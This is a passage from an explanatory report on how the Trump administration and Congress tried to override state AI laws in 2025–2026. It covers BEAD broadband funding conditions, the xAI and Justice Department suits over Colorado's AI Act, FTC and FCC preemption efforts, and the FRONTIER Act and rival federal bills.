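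The day after the announcement, NTIA said that guidance on other uses was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). In late September six senators wrote to ask for it anyway, including Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat who had helped negotiate the 2021 law, and the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy. They called the new round "a worthy goal" but said NTIA could pursue it while releasing money for other uses.

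In the latest step, NTIA sent states lists of possible locations in November. *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reported that state broadband offices have about three months to hear challenges to the lists. The whole process could take nine months from the September notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. By early December 2026, nearly nine months after the deadline, there was still no sign of the AI notice.

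The delay has not put states with AI laws at a further disadvantage, because every state is waiting for non-deployment money, including those that have never regulated AI. The AI condition may be one reason for the wait, since NTIA's lawyers would have to find a defensible version of it, but in March NTIA attributed the delay to the volume of other advice.

### What California could lose

California shows how small the BEAD threat can be for a large state. Its original allocation was about $1.9 billion, and its yearly budget was about $327 billion, according to Adams (2025), in *Budget Bill’s Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States’ Ire*. In August 2026 the administration offered it a construction award of $1.42 billion. The difference gives a rough estimate of its non-deployment money:

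$1.9 billion − $1.42 billion = $0.48 billion

That is a quarter of the state's allocation but only about 0.15% of one year's budget. The estimate could be off by $50 million because the allocation is rounded, and the new construction round may use some of the money. Even so, California could lose a smaller share of its budget than South Dakota stood to lose in the drinking-age case, where the Supreme Court found no coercion. California's loss would also be a single sum, whereas states receive highway money every year.

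Other states have proportionally more to lose. About half of all BEAD money nationally was left over, twice the share left over in California, and a poor rural state has a far smaller budget from which to replace it. Bullock cited Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, two conservative critics of the moratorium, who argued in 2025 that small conservative states need broadband money, while California and New York can do without it and keep enforcing their technology laws. A BEAD condition would therefore put the most pressure on states that mostly vote for the president's party and the least on those whose AI laws the White House most dislikes.

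### A condition that NTIA did impose

NTIA has used BEAD money to restrain state laws, though not AI laws. In October 2025, Roth announced that companies in the program would be exempt from state net neutrality rules and from state price caps for low-income customers (Broadband Breakfast, *Roth*, 2025). Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing content, or charging websites for faster delivery.

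Under condition 50 of BEAD's general terms, a state that accepts a construction award "agrees not to enforce" any law that regulates the price or terms of internet service, or imposes net neutrality, against a company that receives BEAD money. The promise covers the company's business throughout the state, including in places BEAD doesn't fund. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a leaflet for the companies, warns that a state that omits or alters the wording puts its award at risk, and advises companies to report any state that does so.

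California has some of the country's strongest rules of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1, 2026, to accept the $1.42 billion, which would connect 270,000 homes and businesses. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that in return the state would have to stop enforcing those rules, and any similar laws it passed later, for 14 years. Most of the money was to go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX, so the exemption would cover several of the largest providers.

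California announced on November 3 that it was accepting the BEAD money, which consumer advocates had urged it to refuse (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). It said it still wanted to enforce net neutrality and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area who asks. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates these companies, argued in a letter to the Commerce Department that the funding terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. The disagreement will become serious if the state enforces one of these rules against a company with BEAD money, because NTIA would then have to decide whether to act against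 the award.

This condition has almost the same form as the agreements in section 5(b). In both, the state keeps its law but promises not to enforce it while the grant lasts. The condition also shows that a large, wealthy state with a hostile governor may sign such a promise when the grant is big enough and refusing it would leave rural residents without internet. California's complaint about vagueness is based on the rule that a state must be able to understand the terms it accepts.

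An AI condition would be harder to defend than one on price regulation, because laws about chatbots or hiring software don't govern the service that the grant pays for. NTIA argues that price regulation could make BEAD projects unprofitable and divert resources from the areas they serve, though this is disputable.

### Whether states held back

State legislatures kept regulating AI. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June. Illinois lawmakers almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to have protocols against catastrophes and to hire independent auditors. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent", its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said of Trump's threat. By October, Illinois had joined California and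 New York in enacting a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, described expanding regulation and interest from both parties.

This is good evidence that the threat did not stop state regulation in general, but it may still have had some effect. A count of bills leaves out those that nobody introduced and doesn't distinguish narrow bills from sweeping ones. The Associated Press also found that lawmakers had retreated from broad measures, such as making developers responsible for bias, in favor of more specific ones. It attributed that retreat mainly to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed the earlier bills as too onerous for the industry,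 so the funding threat may have played no part in it.

The White House also used more direct pressure. Axios reported in April that officials were calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. If a bill died after such a call, either loyalty to the president or fear of losing a federal grant could explain it. Axios did not say that the callers mentioned money.

Illinois, California and New York are the best-known examples of defiance, but they are weak tests of the threat because they have large budgets and Democratic governors, and Bullock had expected states like these to resist. The threat was more likely to work in poorer Republican states with a lot of BEAD money left over. A fair test would compare those states' AI laws before and after December 2025 with the laws of similar states that had less BEAD money left. Even that comparison would measure the effect of a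 threat that lost credibility as the deadlines passed, and legislators might respond differently if Commerce published a list that included their state.

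## How else has Washington tried to displace state AI laws?

Besides threatening states' funding, Executive Order 14365 told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and asked two federal commissions to look for ways to override those laws. Meanwhile, the White House kept asking Congress to displace the laws by statute, which would be the surest way to do it.

### The suits against Colorado

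The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The theory is that some of these laws already violate the Constitution or conflict with federal law, so a court can strike them down without a new act of Congress. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objected that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a lawsuit, because a court would decide whether the law stands.

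xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the first major case on April 9, 2026, when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI Act. The act required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI, for instance in mortgage lending or hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *xAI v. Weiser*, describes six claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. xAI said the act would make developers give up objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also challenged an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

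The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 under a 1964 civil rights law that lets the United States enter equal protection suits of general public importance. Colorado did not oppose the move. The department argued that the act was itself discriminatory because companies would have to watch their systems' results for disparities between groups, and would then adjust the systems with race and sex in mind to remove them. The Justice Department's (2026) announcement quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the task force, so it is unclear how much the task force contributed.

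The exemption was probably easier to challenge, because courts are suspicious of deliberate racial preferences. The challenge to the act's main duty is harder to sustain, because the department's theory would also cast doubt on federal employment law, which has restricted practices with unintended discriminatory effects since the 1970s.

The case file contains no preemption claim. If xAI and the department won, the court would strike down Colorado's act because of what it requires, and another state could keep a differently worded law. Lawsuits of this kind therefore have to challenge state laws one at a time.

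On April 27 a magistrate judge approved the parties' request for a pause. Weiser may not take action over any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days afterward. The pause also covers any replacement for the act passed in the same legislative session. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado finishes the rules implementing the law. The docket showed no ruling as of mid-November.

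### Why Colorado rewrote its act

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Companies must tell people when they use these tools and let them correct inaccurate personal data. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

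The timing suggests that the suits worked. Lawmakers introduced the bill one week after the Justice Department joined the case, and Polis signed it within two weeks. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reported that, according to the sponsors, repealing the old act would make the case moot. Before the bill passed, a National Law Review article attributed the effort "in part" to pressure from the Trump administration, whose executive order had criticized the act four months earlier.

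But Colorado's Democrats had wanted changes for much longer. When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he issued a statement expressing "reservations" about its effect on innovation. xAI quoted that statement with approval in its complaint, along with similar concerns from five other Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, whom it was suing, according to News From The States. Polis had also supported the moratorium in Congress, as EPIC pointed out.

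The legislature had twice tried to rewrite the act but had only delayed it until June 30, 2026. In October 2025, two months before Trump's order, Polis formed a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates. The group published a proposal in mid-March, about three weeks before xAI sued. The legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), so the suits cannot be the reason for the new law's terms.

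The suits may have affected when Colorado's new act passed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) noted that with two weeks left in the session, nobody had formally introduced a bill. The approaching June 30 date could also explain the late rush, although the court's pause had made that date less urgent. The suits probably weakened the old act's defenders, but Colorado seemed likely to narrow the act anyway.

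Colorado's rewrite of its AI law has not ended xAI's suit. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the suit delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the pause stops him from doing so until after a ruling, so it could take effect with nobody able to enforce it. xAI may also amend its complaint to challenge the new version.

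The Justice Department has since supported xAI against another state. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), it filed a statement of interest in August in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images. A statement of interest lets the government give its views in a case. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and the Minnesota filing makes that assurance less convincing.

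### The FTC and the FCC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Executive Order 14365 asked it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful outputs. Under the administration's theory of implied preemption, a company that alters a model's accurate answer to comply with state law deceives its customers, so it cannot obey both the state and the FTC, and federal law prevails.

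On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it clashes with federal regulation. The general principle is ordinary law, but there is a dispute over whether Colorado's act created such a conflict. For example, a lender could often reduce discrimination by no longer using a particular kind of data, which need not deceive anybody.

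EPIC replied in comments on July 31 that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is a little too broad, because a formal FTC rule can sometimes displace a conflicting state law. But the commission proposed only a policy statement, which tells the public how an agency reads the law and does not bind courts. In practice, its use would be that the Justice Department or a company could cite it in a lawsuit.

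The main example was also out of date, because Colorado had replaced the act in May. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the federal campaign still centered on the repealed law. Broadband Breakfast was still calling the statement "proposed" on November 29.

The FCC could in principle write a binding rule that preempts state AI laws. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan called on it to study those laws, the FCC asked about them in a public inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. In his order, Trump then told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

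The FCC has 90 days to open that proceeding once the Commerce Department identifies onerous state AI laws. Commerce appears not to have published its list, so the 90 days have not begun. The larger obstacle is that the FCC may have no authority over AI, an objection Venzke raised to the Action Plan's request. A court would look for a provision in the Communications Act that allows the FCC to regulate what AI developers disclose.

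### Trying again in Congress

A statute would avoid these disputes over authority, but Congress would have to pass it. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of "50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so opponents of preemption would have had to vote against military policy to stop it. Opponents objected, as they had in the summer, that Congress would be removing state protections without enacting its own. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, acknowledged that preemption would not be in the bill. Days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

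On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework, a set of recommendations to Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC described it the same day as "light on protection". The framework did not displace any state law by itself, and its supporters still needed Democratic votes to pass a bill in the Senate.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise on June 4, when they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still apply general laws to AI and regulate how people and companies use it. The draft was much narrower than the moratorium, which would also have covered AI use.

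The draft would also set federal rules in exchange, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow procedures for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was imminent risk of death or serious injury. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and set fines of up to $1 million a day.

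Trahan's office said California would lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks that identify AI-made content. It said California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful models would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The federal rules resembled those state laws, so Californians would have kept much of the protection, but their legislature could not have strengthened it for three years.

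That was the main complaint. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn existing state protections into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the whole bill was "net-negative as written".

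### The FRONTIER Act and floor preemption

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with the same four co-sponsors who had backed the draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The summary gives no end date for the preemption. Laws that protect minors, laws of general application, and rules for companies that merely use AI would remain.

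The bill's federal duties depend on a developer's size. Any developer of a "frontier" model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed outside organization to continually assess whether their safety measures were adequate.

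The bill also added a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary of the June draft does not mention this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to replace state safety rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. Colorado's law on automated decisions would mostly survive the bill because it covers how companies use AI in areas such as hiring and housing. Trump's order had singled out that anti-discrimination law, so passing the bill would leave much of the White House's complaint unresolved.

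Supporters of the bill had reservations about its timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write three important sets of rules, so if preemption began at once, developers could spend at least six months without either the state laws or their replacements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

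House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for "a strong floor" that states could exceed. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would instead push through their own bill after the November elections, while they still controlled Congress. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a possible alternative from senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar seemed far from agreement.

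Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, as Targeted News Service reported. The revision adopts floor preemption, which would displace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones standing, much as the federal minimum wage does. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

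In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

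Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the technology industry as still seeking a single national set of rules in late November. The shift to a federal floor would not provide one, because a developer would have to meet the federal minimum and also comply with any stricter state law. The three proposals are not law, and Trump could veto any of them.

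Floor preemption would also create disputes. A state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does, but from fewer companies. Courts would probably have to decide whether the state law is stronger or weaker than the federal one, unless the federal law assigned that decision to an agency.
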